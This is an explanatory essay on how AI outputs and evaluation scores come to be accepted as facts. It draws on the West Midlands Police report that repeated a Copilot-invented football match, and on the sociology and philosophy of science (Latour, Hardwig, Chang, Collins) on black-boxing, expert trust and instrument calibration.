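# How AI outputs and evaluation scores come to be treated as facts

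## What it means to treat a machine's output as a fact

Black-boxing happens when people stop questioning how a result or a device came about and attend only to what goes in and what comes out. The word comes from engineering, where a black box is a device that engineers describe only by its inputs and outputs. Sociologists of science, including Bruno Latour, borrowed the term to explain how a disputed laboratory claim becomes a fact that nobody argues about. The idea now also applies to language models. People copy text the models produce into briefings, court papers and school essays, and companies and governments choose between models by their test scores, mostly without knowing how the text or the scores were produced.

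One such sentence reached a council in Birmingham, England, in October 2025. West Midlands Police were briefing the council's safety advisory group, which makes recommendations on safety at sports grounds, about a football match on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the group advised that visiting fans should get no tickets. After public criticism, its chair asked the police for a written account of their intelligence. An officer wrote in a report for a meeting on 24 October that Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the home secretary, that one interviewee had traced the statement to a search with Microsoft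 Copilot, an AI tool, and had called it "an AI hallucination".

A member of the group who opened that report saw an opponent, a competition and a date. She could not see that software had written the claim, what an officer had typed to get it, whether the answer came with links, or whether anyone had followed them. These details are part of the statement's conditions of production, meaning the people, materials, choices and steps that produced it. Because the report left them out, the invented match looked just like the true statements around it.

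The police force also seems to have lost track of where the mistake came from. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from "one individual doing one Google search", according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). He later apologised and wrote, in a letter quoted in Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*, that he had "understood and been advised" that a Google search was the source. On 26 August 2026, the police complaints body, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, who has since left the post, and of four others over the ban. The announcement was not a finding against any of them.

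The ban can't be blamed on the chatbot, because the group gave its advice eight days before the report existed, and Cooke found that the invented match played no part in the police briefing on the day. He also listed seven other inaccuracies in the report and attributed much of the trouble to confirmation bias. Some of the lost history had nothing to do with software. The officer who spoke to Dutch police about an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes. The number of Dutch officers on duty there was 5,000 according to the report, about 2,000 according to the force's own record of the briefing, and 1,200 according to the Dutch commanders.

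### A relation between people and a thing

An electrical engineer who draws an amplifier as a black box writes down only the voltages that enter and leave it. She may know the circuit well and omit it because her calculation does not need it. A black box in this sense is a way of describing a device, whereas black-boxing is a change in people's attitude toward a device, a number or a sentence.

Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, call black-boxing "a relational concept, not an objective property". Whether a machine is a black box depends on whether people take its output for granted or treat it as open to investigation. The paper takes an example from Latour and Steve Woolgar's study of a working laboratory, where the staff ordinarily trusted a mass spectrometer to turn samples into signals. When a result was wildly different from what they expected, the staff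 had to ask whether the machine was faulty or the theory was wrong. At that moment the spectrometer stopped being a black box for them, without anyone having to open it.

The same device can therefore be a black box for one person and an open question for another at the same time. An office worker might ask a chatbot about football fixtures, read the answer and move on. An engineer at the company that built the same chatbot may spend that afternoon counting how often it invents fixtures, and he would not put one of its answers into a report without checking it.

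The makers of a technology don't always doubt it, nor do its users always trust it. MacKenzie (1998) argued in *The Certainty Trough* that confidence in a technology does not rise or fall in a straight line with closeness to it. Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, found that modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. People who build something know more ways it can fail, but they also have more invested in its success.

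Geiger and colleagues ask who gets to be sceptical and who has to suspend disbelief when something is black-boxed. They do not consider black-boxing a fault in itself. In Birmingham, the police sent an unusually large and senior delegation to the advisory group, and Cooke concluded that the force had pressed its case so hard that the members had little or no option but to accept it. A reader in the members' position may have doubts but no good way to act on them.

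### Opacity is a different matter

In discussions of AI, "black box" usually refers instead to the difficulty of understanding why a model gave the output it did. The better word for this is opacity, which means that someone cannot follow how an input became an output. In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, as when a company keeps its training text to itself. The second is lack of technical skill, since most police officers could not read the code even if the company published everything. The third is the complexity of the system. An engineer with full access can print every number inside a large model and still be unable to say why those numbers led to West Ham.

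The remedy depends on which of the three is at work. A disclosure law can address secrecy but not complexity. Geiger and colleagues cite Burrell's complaint that writers on algorithms often fail to distinguish deliberate concealment from the difficulty of interpretation.

Opacity and black-boxing can each occur without the other. Many AI researchers train and compare their systems on standard public datasets, whose examples people have marked with supposedly correct labels. Anyone can download such a dataset and look for bad labels, but hardly anyone questions them. Geiger and colleagues write that the making of these labels is "routinely black-boxed". Researchers take the labels as given and argue about what to do with them.

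The Copilot answer, by contrast, came under intense scrutiny after the Dutch police disputed parts of the report and newspapers found that the West Ham match had never happened. Cooke's inspectors held 20 interviews and gathered about 200 documents on the police assessment as a whole. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the result of a parliamentary inquiry, adds that some key claims about the disorder in Amsterdam had also begun as a Copilot query, and that senior officers had repeated them in meetings and to the committee. The model remained as opaque as before, but people could question its output without understanding how the model worked.

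### The steps behind a chatbot answer

The answer on a user's screen comes from a long series of decisions by other people. For a chatbot that can search the web, these steps usually happen in the order below. Nobody could tell from the sentence in the police report which step went wrong.

The developer first selects training text, typically a vast number of web pages along with books, computer code and other documents. Staff write filters to remove duplicates, spam and pages they judge to be low quality, and they set a date after which they collect nothing more. A filter that removes pages made up mostly of tables would discard many archives of football results, leaving the model with fewer real fixtures to learn from.

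Next, in pretraining, the software works through the text piece by piece and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the word or part of a word that came next. This procedure doesn't check whether statements are true. A model can give a high probability to a sentence that pairs two well-known clubs with a European competition and a Thursday in November, even if the match never took place, because the sentence resembles thousands of accurate ones. One choice at this stage is the model's size, since a larger model generally retains more facts that rarely appear in the text.

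A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, the developer has people, or another AI model following written criteria, compare or grade sample answers. Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The graders' instructions strongly affect the result. The finished assistant will admit ignorance more often if graders are told to rate "I could find no such match" above a fluent guess, and less often if they favour complete, confident answers.

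When the company puts the model into a product, it writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before each user's question and the user normally does not see. The company might tell the model to give a source for every factual claim, or to keep answers short. If the model had been told to give sources, an officer would have had a link to click, or a reason to wonder why there was none.

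If the chatbot has a search function, software then turns the question into a search query, ranks the results and adds passages from some of them to the text the model works from. Somebody has decided how many passages to add and which sites to prefer. If the passages had included the official fixture list, the model would have had the right answer to work from, but a fan's speculation about a possible draw could have led it to a wrong one.

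The last step is sampling. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random in accordance with those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. The software in effect raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they again add up to one:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

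Suppose, with invented figures, that a model partway through an answer gives a 70% probability to words that report no recent match and 30% to words that name an opponent. At a temperature of 1, about 30% of users who ask the identical question will get a named opponent. The share drops to about 16% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to about 40% at 2. Two officers who asked the same question could therefore have received opposite answers, and each answer would have looked like the chatbot's view.

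A benchmark score condenses even more steps than a single output does. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks on which a model's output satisfied the rule. Each output results from all the steps above, and the score also depends on decisions about which tasks to include, which answers to count as correct and what software to put around the model during the test.

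### Why nobody can check everything

People cannot avoid relying on processes they have not examined. The philosopher John Hardwig explained why in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because the carburettor needed rebuilding, but he had evidence for neither. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much to gather in one lifetime and much of it takes years of training to understand.

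Hardwig described the alternative as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. B, the layperson, may not have done the inquiry and may be unable to do it or even to understand A's evidence. Hardwig held that B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational the more their society knew, which he thought absurd. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred. Asking other experts which expert to trust helps, but the layperson then has to rely on their judgment too.

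Scientists also rely on results they have not checked themselves. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment. Five groups in different places then divided up the analysis, measuring some 300,000 events to isolate 47. Hardwig wrote that many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own article was arrived at. Scientists usually repeat one another's experiments only if the result is important and something about it seems wrong.

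Hardwig claimed that B's reasons, though good, are evidence only that A knows what he is talking about, and not evidence for p. This leads him towards the odd conclusion that a person can know something without having any evidence for it. Almassi (2007) disputes the claim in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, and argues that we can avoid the paradox by dropping it, while still accepting that we depend on experts. Their disagreement matters little for the question of when to rely on an unexamined process, since both accept that such reliance is often reasonable.

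According to Hardwig, a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Laypeople usually cannot check whether it does, but Hardwig allowed that they may sometimes refuse to defer for reasons they can judge themselves, such as the expert having a stake in the outcome or covering for colleagues.

The members of the Birmingham advisory group had good reason to think that the police had made the necessary inquiries, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report had never passed through the force's own intelligence staff. For the West Ham match, the group relied on the officer who wrote the report, and the officer relied on a Copilot search. Neither the group nor the officer had evidence that the match took place, and checking either club's results for November 2023 would have shown that it did not.

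## From the engineer's black box to the sociology of facts, 1940s to 1993

Electronics engineers in the 1940s drew black boxes, deliberately leaving their contents unexamined, long before sociologists took an interest in the practice. For example, a sealed unit with three on-off switches and one lamp has eight possible switch settings. An engineer who tries all eight can make a complete table of what the lamp does and use the unit in a larger design without opening it. She can't learn from the table how the unit works, because many different circuits would light the lamp in the same pattern. The table may also mislead her if the unit has a memory, because the lamp could then respond to the order in which she set the switches. She would have to try sequences of settings, with no obvious point at which to stop.

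Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took up the idea, among them the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby. In *Science in Action*, Latour (1987) describes how cyberneticians drew a little box in place of any machinery or set of commands that was too complex. Anyone reading such a diagram can see from the box where its author stopped looking, but readers of the West Midlands police report had no such marker.

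The term "black box" entered sociology when Richard Whitley, a British sociologist, used it to criticize his colleagues in a paper for *The sociology of science* (1972), a monograph from the University of Keele. Sociologists had measured how fast science grew, who paid for it and which papers cited which. Whitley complained that they left the content of science unexamined, as if it were a sealed unit that sociology had no business opening.

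### Two years in a hormone laboratory

In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) shared that dissatisfaction and tried to remedy it by watching scientists at work. Latour, then a young French philosopher, arrived at the Salk Institute in California in October 1975. By his own account, he knew no science and spoke very poor English. He spent nearly two years with Roger Guillemin's group, which studied the hormones the brain uses to control the pituitary gland. He then wrote the book with Woolgar, an English sociologist.

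They tell much of the story through a fictional observer who knows what chairs and coats are for but not what the staff are doing. He is struck by how much everybody writes. Technicians label hundreds of tubes and pencil large numbers on the fur of rats. The doctors sit in offices among drafts and marked-up articles. About every ten days a secretary posts a paper, which the staff regard as the laboratory's product.

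He follows one experiment from the animals to a paper. A technician injects a rat and draws a sample, and a colleague empties it into a numbered tube and notes the time. Over several days they add liquids, shake the tubes and refrigerate them. They then put the tubes into a counter, which prints a sheet of figures. Somebody tears off the sheet and has the tubes thrown away, although they took a week's work and several hundred dollars to prepare. The figures go into a computer and the sheet into a file. A technician draws a single curve from the computer's printout, then files the printout too. The doctors discuss the curve's peaks and slopes, and a few days later a neater version appears in a paper they are submitting for publication.

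Latour and Woolgar define an inscription device as a piece of equipment, or an arrangement of several, that can turn a material substance into a figure or diagram the people in the offices can use directly. In this case, the inscription device is the whole bioassay, the procedure that measures a substance by its effect on living tissue. The counter is one part of the bioassay and does not qualify on its own, because nobody could use its raw figures in an argument. A centrifuge does not qualify either, because it only changes the state of the material. Once the curve exists, the staff treat it as directly related to the substance and leave the rats, the tubes and the week of shaking out of their discussions of what it means.

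So scientists, as well as sociologists, were responsible for black boxes. According to a note in *Laboratory Life*, Whitley had missed that scientists spend most of their time creating them, by separating pieces of knowledge from the circumstances that gave rise to them.

Guillemin's staff were angry at the suggestion that they were engaged in a literary activity, and replied that they were writing about something, namely neuroendocrinology. Jonas Salk, the institute's founder, wrote a friendly introduction to the book but said that many details of his own work did not fit its account. The staff had a point, because a description of the paperwork can explain how a curve got into a journal but not why the curve rose rather than fell, which depended partly on how the rats responded.

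The book also sorts written claims into five types by how much qualification they carry. Latour and Woolgar's extended example is TRF, a brain hormone that makes the pituitary release another hormone, which acts on the thyroid. Chemists now describe TRF as a chain of three amino acids. Such a claim might begin as a guess in conversation or at the end of a paper (type 1). A scientist then proposes it with some evidence and a call for more tests (type 2). Others write that a certain group reported the structure in a certain year (type 3). A textbook author later states the structure without mentioning the group or the year (type 4). Eventually people stop stating it because everyone they work with assumes it, and a physiologist orders a bottle of TRF to use in an experiment on something else (type 5). A claim can move back down the scale if someone finds a reason to mention its origin again.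 Much of the work in Guillemin's laboratory was trying to move the group's own claims up and sometimes a rival's claims down.

Instruments helped make claims hard to dispute. Thin-layer chromatography identifies a substance by how far a solvent carries it across a coated plate, so two different substances that travel equally far may look the same. A mass spectrometer turns molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass and charge, producing a much more detailed pattern. Latour and Woolgar say that the spectrometer is "no more truthful" than the older method, only more powerful. They write that anyone could in principle contest an argument that relied on it, but a critic would have to modify the theory behind the machine. That would be so hard that in practice nobody tries, except perhaps in a scientific revolution. Geiger and colleagues noted that the staff could still suspect a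 fault when one reading looked absurd.

The spectrometer is "powerful" in two senses. It rules out more of the rival structures, which is a good reason to believe the result. It also depends on physics that few biologists can dispute, which gives them a reason to keep quiet whether or not the result is right. Latour and Woolgar emphasize the second sense, but explaining why scientists trust the machine requires both.

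### Closed boxes and the sentences that reopen them

Lingua Franca, an American magazine about academic life, credited Latour with making the engineers' term "black box" a central concept in the study of science. He did so mainly in *Science in Action*, which opens in Paris in October 1985. John Whittaker, a visiting computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur, is writing programs that draw DNA in three dimensions on an Eclipse MV/8000 computer. He does not know whether the institute will renew his fellowship, or whether his programs can handle millions of base pairs. He has no trouble with the double helix or the computer, and Latour calls both of them black boxes.

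Latour then goes back to a time when both were open. In 1951, James Watson and Francis Crick do not know whether DNA has two strands or three, or whether the phosphates are on the inside or the outside. Linus Pauling, the most famous chemist of the day, later proposes three strands but leaves out the hydrogen atoms that would hold them together. Watson builds a model using the shapes of the DNA bases given in textbooks. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer who shares the office, then tells him that chemists had chosen those shapes on weak evidence. With the shapes Donohue recommends, the bases pair up neatly. The computer is similarly unsettled while Tom West's team builds it in Westborough, Massachusetts, against the wishes of part of the company. The prototype runs smoothly for about four hours and then crashes, and the firm that makes its new chips is going bankrupt.

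Latour objects to the usual explanation of such endings, that the machine convinced everyone because it worked and the model because it was right. He writes that the Eclipse "was not a good machine before it worked", so West could not win over the software department by pointing to a reliability it did not yet have. He had to let the programmers try it, find out what failed, and fix it before they lost patience.

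Latour shows the same thing happening in writing with a claim by Andrew Schally, a New Orleans scientist and rival of Guillemin. Schally had published the structure of growth hormone releasing hormone, a brain substance that makes the pituitary release growth hormone, as a chain of ten amino acids. Written flatly, as in a textbook, the claim has no author, place or date. Latour puts it into two longer sentences, each with a speaker. One speaker says that hospitals can begin clinical studies of certain cases of dwarfism now that Dr Schally has discovered the structure. The other says that Schally has claimed this structure for several years, but that by a troubling coincidence the same chain occurs in haemoglobin, a blood protein that often contaminates brain extract when incompetent people purify it.

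The sentence about hospitals is what Latour calls a positive modality, because the speaker uses the claim as a settled premise and goes on to something else. The sentence about haemoglobin is a negative modality, because the speaker leads the listener back to how Schally made the claim. By Latour's definition, someone who went through Schally's purification step by step and found it sound would also be using a negative modality, so the term doesn't imply hostility.

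What people do next depends on which sentence they believe. An investor who accepts the first might buy shares in a drug company, while one who accepts the second would want to know how the laboratory cleans its extracts. Latour then has a defender of Schally reply that the criticism comes from his old foe Guillemin. A listener must now judge Guillemin's honesty and ask a physiologist whether the same chemical sequence could carry two different messages in the blood. Each reply changes the status of the original claim without changing its wording.

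These sentences are invented, but the quarrel was real. D. F. Veber and colleagues had pointed out the match with haemoglobin, and Schally wrote in a note added to his paper that the significance of their observation "remains to be established". In 1982 Guillemin published a different structure. He wrote that nobody had yet unequivocally characterised the hormone "despite earlier claims to the contrary", and cited Schally for one of those claims. Latour had done his fieldwork in Guillemin's laboratory, so he had seen Guillemin's side of the rivalry much more closely than Schally's.

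A test score can go through the same changes. Suppose a law firm reads in a brochure that a language model, Model K, scores 84% on a contract law exam. One partner writes to her colleagues, "Since Model K scores 84% in contract law, it can draft our leases and one lawyer can check them." The partners start to discuss staffing. Another partner writes, "The vendor reports 84% on 50 questions that it picked itself, and it counted a question as correct if any of five attempts was right." Now they discuss the questions and the attempts. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly on each attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in five is 1 − (1 − p)^5, assuming independent attempts and equally hard questions. A score of 84% then corresponds to a p of about 0.31. Neither partner has disputed the 84%, but the 31% is more relevant to a firm that plans to use the model's first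 draft.

### What it costs to disagree

The second partner needed only a page of the vendor's small print. Doubt usually takes more work, and Latour explains why the work increases. He invents a conversation in which a man mentions a new cure for dwarfism and his friend scoffs. The friend keeps scoffing when he hears that the news came from a magazine, and even when it turns out to have been *The Times*. He gives way only on learning that the article referred to a paper in *Nature* by a Nobel laureate and six colleagues, funded by large public institutions, though he hasn't read the paper. Latour counts the people whose honesty or judgment the friend would have had to question, including the authors, the journal's referees, the Nobel committee and the boards that awarded the grants.

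Hardwig would call it reasonable for the friend to give in, since those people were probably in a position to know. Latour describes the friend as finding himself outnumbered. Both descriptions can fit the same conversation, but unlike Latour, Hardwig thinks the crowd matters only if someone in it has the evidence.

If the friend reads on, he finds more black boxes. Latour shows that one of Schally's papers had links to 35 other papers, from 16 journals and books. One of the works it cites supports a premise that even Guillemin accepted, that the brain controls the release of growth hormone. Others describe methods, such as the chemical procedure for taking apart a chain of amino acids in sequence. A critic who doubts the structure can look for a mistake in any of these methods, but each has its own authors, equipment and earlier literature.

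The critic's task gets harder in two ways. First, a claim that relies on many earlier results gives her more places to search for a fault. Suppose it relies on 20 results, each with an independent 99% chance of being sound. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so there is nearly one chance in five that something is wrong, but she may still have to open every black box to find it. Second, she has more to explain if she is right. If she finds a fault in a method that thousands of laboratories use, she has to explain why their results seemed to come out well, which is what protected the mass spectrometer.

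Scientists can also make it harder for one another to challenge a claim. Guillemin redefined research on TRF as the search for its chemical structure, which required far more sophisticated equipment than a study of its effects. According to Latour and Woolgar, this cut the number of his potential competitors by three-quarters. The change produced better evidence and left fewer people able to challenge it.

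A long list of references therefore takes the reader work to check and is only weak evidence for the claim. Latour acknowledges that authors misquote papers, cite them out of habit, or add irrelevant ones. Schally's list even included evidence against his own claim. Anyone who looked up reference 32, the paper by Veber and colleagues, would have found the haemoglobin problem.

Whether people check a claim depends partly on the stakes. Guillemin's group also worked on somatostatin, a hormone that mattered for treating diabetes, and other scientists carefully checked each of the group's articles on it. By contrast, *Laboratory Life* reports that the field at first accepted any article on endorphin as fact, however wild its conjectures.

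### Status and truth

Latour draws from these cases what he calls his first principle, that making facts and machines is a collective process. He writes that the fate of what we say and make "is in later users' hands". A sentence becomes a fact or a fiction only through what other people do with it.

This is hard to dispute if "fact" means a claim that people have stopped questioning. A claim has that status because of how people treat it, and a historian can establish it by reading what later authors did with the claim. Whether Schally's claim is true depends on whether the molecule in the pig's brain has the structure he gave it. A claim can be accepted as fact and still be false, as Watson's textbooks show. Every book he consulted presented the shapes he copied as fact, and a model of DNA that used them was wrong. For a while, readers of the police report also accepted the Birmingham football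 match as fact.

Latour does not always separate whether a statement is accepted from whether it is true. In another of his examples, a company is deciding whether to invest in electric cars, and someone objects that people will never buy them because they are sluggish. Latour says that what consumers buy will make this objection right or wrong. That is correct here, because the objection is a prediction about consumers, but he wrongly extends the lesson to statements in general. If Schally's ten amino acids were only a fragment of haemoglobin, they would not have helped a child to grow, even if every textbook had printed them.

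A realist, who holds that such things are as they are whatever people believe, can press the objection further. If later users decide, something must explain their decisions. Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin had the X-ray pictures of DNA, and they accepted the double helix after comparing it with their data. The data could have contradicted it, as the chemistry had contradicted Pauling's three-stranded model.

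Part of Latour's answer is that nobody in 1951 could look up the structure of DNA to see who was right, so a historian who says scientists agreed because the model was true relies on knowledge they did not yet have. Historians are sensible to avoid judging a dispute by its outcome, but this gives no reason to think that the scientists' agreement created the structure of DNA.

Latour also denies that he ever meant to do away with reality. In *Do You Believe in Reality*, he recalls his astonishment when a colleague asked him the question in the title. He replies that studies like his have added reality to science, because they show scientists working with instruments and the other nonhuman things that a laboratory brings into human life. *Laboratory Life* had already said that calling TRF constructed did not deny its solidity as a fact. For the second edition, in 1986, he and Woolgar dropped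 "social" from the original subtitle, *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*.

On this reading, rats and X-rays help determine the result, as colleagues do, which is most of what the realist wanted. The two sides still differ over whether things exist before anyone discovers them. Latour (1996) discusses a picture from *Paris Match* of French scientists with the mummy of Ramses II, who, according to the caption, fell ill three thousand years after his death. He uses it to show how much work it takes to extend Koch's bacillus, the germ that causes tuberculosis, to distant places and times. But if Ramses had tuberculosis, he had it while he was alive, even though finding the germ in his mummy takes a modern laboratory and the diagnosis came three thousand years later.

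A narrower version of Latour's thesis is defensible and still useful. Later users determine whether a claim counts as a fact, but not whether it is true, unless the claim is about what those users will do. Watching how people use a claim can show how much they trust it, but finding out whether they should trust it requires examining how the claim was made.

### Winner's objection

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, worried less about truth than about what people were looking for inside the black box. He presented his criticism at a conference in Puerto Rico in 1991 and published a journal version in 1993 as *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He was criticizing the social constructivists, who studied machines much as Latour and Woolgar had studied facts. Social constructivists such as Wiebe Bijker trace a machine's final form to the social groups that helped shape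 it. They call it closure when those groups decide that the machine's problems are solved.

Winner granted that such studies showed that designers had choices. But he complained that the studies neglected how those choices affected everyone who had to live with the machine, and that they overlooked the people who had no part in the design. He wanted scholars to ask which possibilities were never considered, and to have some moral standpoint from which to oppose a technology.

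The criticism also applies to Latour's method of following scientists and engineers while they argue. In the growth-hormone example, people with dwarfism appear only as future recipients of a drug. An observer who follows the dispute from laboratory to laboratory may never meet one of them.

Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, defended the constructivists. He argued that their relativism is a rule of method. Historians may not explain a machine's success by its greater efficiency, because people settle what counts as working well while they are still disputing the design. The rule doesn't imply that all technologies are equally acceptable. He also denied that the approach ignores power. Groups come to a design with very different resources, closure is rarely a democratic agreement, and the school's concepts help to reveal which options never came up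 for decision. Since people outside engineering have already influenced some designs, weaker groups could in principle do so too. They could do so even after closure, because people can reopen any black box with enough work.

That last condition is a large concession, because the groups Winner had in mind are usually the least able to pay for the work. Aibar saw this, and thought these groups needed practical resources more than moral advice from scholars, since they generally know their own interests quite well. His reply shows that constructivists could study excluded people and the effects of machines on them, but not that they had done much of it. He admitted that explicit political concern was still too rare among constructivists. He pointed to Bijker's recent work as a sign of change, but agreed with Winner that without such change the field risked becoming purely academic.

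Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, has since tried to join the two approaches. His *Critical Constructivism* combines close study of particular designs, and of the public controversies they provoke, with a broader criticism of technological society that draws on Marxist studies of labour and the Frankfurt School of social theory.

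## How laboratory instruments come to be trusted: studies from 1985 to 2004

Scientists use most of their instruments without examining how they were made or how they work, as Guillemin's staff usually did with their mass spectrometer, and they are often right to. A chemist doesn't need to know who blew the glass of her thermometer, how even its bore is, or how the maker decided where to put the zero if she, or somebody she relies on, has checked its readings at known temperatures. Checking an instrument against a known standard and correcting its readings is called calibration.

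### A correction from ice and steam

Suppose her thermometer reads 0.4 in melting ice and 99.0 in steam at standard atmospheric pressure, where it should read 0 and 100. She assumes that the reading R rises by the same amount for every degree of true temperature T:

R = a + bT

The ice gives a = 0.4. The steam gives 99.0 = 0.4 + 100b, so b = 0.986. She then solves for the true temperature:

T = (R − 0.4) / 0.986

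A reading of 50.0 becomes 49.6 / 0.986, or about 50.3. She subtracts 0.4 at the bottom of the scale, adds 1.0 at the top, and changes nothing at about 28.6.

She still doesn't know why the thermometer is wrong. The glass may have shrunk with age, or the maker may have marked the scale carelessly. She doesn't need to know, because its readings in ice and steam show the combined effect of all the causes.

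Checks in ice and steam reveal a thermometer's error at only two points, and the correction depends on several assumptions. The ice and steam must be at 0 and 100°C, which salt in the ice or low air pressure would prevent. The liquid must expand evenly in a tube of even width, since a narrow stretch halfway up would make the reading at 50°C wrong without affecting either check. The thermometer must not have changed since the check. Its error must also depend on the temperature alone, so that a correction found in ice and steam also holds in acid or in a patient's mouth. Checking more points can deal with an uneven tube. The last assumption is harder to test, because it covers uses that nobody tried during the calibration.

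### Fixed points before thermometers

Chemists can now look up the temperature of melting ice, but Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) asks how anybody could have established it without a thermometer they already trusted. Thermometers were common long before their readings meant much. In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers marked their scales using "Standards kept by each particular Workman, without any agreement or reference to one another".

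Thermometer makers needed what *Inventing Temperature* calls fixed points, phenomena that always take place at the same temperature. Showing that a point is fixed seems to require measuring its temperature on different days using a thermometer with a reliable scale, but making such a scale requires fixed points.

People got around this problem by starting with a cruder instrument, the thermoscope. It is a tube of liquid or air with no numbers on it, and it shows only whether one thing is warmer than another. People could check it roughly against their own sense of hot and cold. Someone who puts a thermoscope in melting ice in January and again in March can see, without numbers, whether the liquid returns to the same scratch on the glass. If it does, either the ice was equally cold both times or the ice and the tube changed in ways that cancelled out. The second explanation becomes hard to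 believe once several tubes with different liquids all return to their own scratches.

The boiling point was harder to fix because it depends on air pressure, and because water in a clean, smooth vessel can get several degrees hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to make thermometry more consistent. The committee recommended holding the thermometer in the steam rather than the water, since the steam's temperature was much steadier. The "steam at standard pressure" in the chemist's procedure therefore came from an investigation, although she can use it without having heard of the committee.

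A thermometer that is accurate at two fixed points can still be wrong between them. Jean-André De Luc published a test for this in 1772. Equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, should reach a temperature halfway between the two. On De Luc's scale, which ran from 0 to 80, the calculated temperature was 40, but his mercury thermometer read 38.6, even though it was accurate at both ends. On a 100-degree scale, that would be a reading of about 48.3 instead of 50. The error might have come from the mercury or from the calculation, which assumes that a given amount of heat warms cold water and hot water by the same number of degrees. Nobody could check that assumption without a trustworthy thermometer.

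Chang thinks that such circles are normal and clearest in quantitative measurement, where observations depend on theories that themselves need observations to support them. On The HPS Podcast, he discussed his answer, epistemic iteration, in which people start from an imperfect position and use what they learn from it to correct that position. People used the thermoscope to help find the fixed points, then used the fixed points to make a thermometer with numbers, which was good enough to show that the temperature of boiling water was less constant than they had thought.

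Standards that agree with one another might all be wrong, but this is less likely when they work differently. Mercury, alcohol and air expand for different physical reasons and have different faults, so agreement among thermometers using these three substances is better evidence than agreement among three mercury thermometers from the same workshop.

### Witnesses and the air pump

When Robert Boyle began experimenting with an air pump in 1659, he had no older instrument to compare it with. He also couldn't start from sensation, as thermometer makers could with hot and cold, because nobody can feel a vacuum. *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, is about the dispute over his results.

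Boyle's pump drew air out of a large glass globe, but it leaked, and very few people owned one. Boyle therefore showed his trials to witnesses of good standing and published long descriptions, including his failures, for readers who would never see a pump. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied that the globe was ever empty.

If a dozen people saw a candle go out in the globe of Boyle's air pump, a reader in another city has good reason to believe that it went out. But the witnesses could not see whether the globe was empty, so adding another dozen would not have answered Hobbes. To answer him, Boyle needed an argument about what the pump did to the air, and Hobbes disputed that argument.

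### Weber's detector and the experimenter's regress

The same difficulty arose in a modern dispute over gravitational waves. General relativity predicts that accelerating masses emit these waves, which should make a large object vibrate very faintly as they pass. Around 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them with heavy metal bars. Heat also makes a bar vibrate, so some pulses will always cross any threshold by chance. Weber therefore looked for pulses that reached two distant bars at the same moment more often than expected by chance. Other groups built their own bars and did not reproduce his result.

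Weber seems to have been wrong, unless the other bars were too insensitive to detect gravitational waves. To test whether a bar is good, physicists need to check that it detects the waves when they arrive, but they need a good detector to know whether waves are arriving. The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists during the dispute, called this circle the experimenter's regress.

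The regress appears when people have no agreed sign of success apart from the result in dispute. It doesn't affect every difficult instrument. Collins also followed a scientist named Harrison, who had great trouble building two lasers even though he already knew the type and had excellent contacts with experts. Everyone could agree on whether he had succeeded, because a working laser of this type could vaporize concrete. Franklin and Collins quote Collins's remark that here "the circle was readily broken" in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016).

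In that situation, Collins argued, experiments alone could not end the quarrel, because a physicist who found nothing could conclude either that there were no waves or that he lacked the skill to detect them. Other physicists in the field criticized all but one of the six attempts to repeat Weber's work. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) reports that Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped to build one of the rival detectors, published the first flat rejection of Weber's claim, and that this seemed to trigger similar statements from others. In a letter to Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, Garwin wrote that the Maryland group had published "no credible evidence at all". By about 1975 nearly everyone except Weber and his supporters considered the matter closed.

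Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of experiments, replied that the critics had better reasons than Garwin's confidence. For one, they had calibrated their detectors by giving the bars small electrical pushes of known energy and checking that the detectors recorded them. Weber's method of analysing the data picked up these pulses less well than theirs did. Weber answered that a real wave might not resemble an electrical push. He also suggested, as Franklin recounts in Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, that the bars might be more sensitive than anyone assumed, because a passing wave could release energy already stored in the metal.

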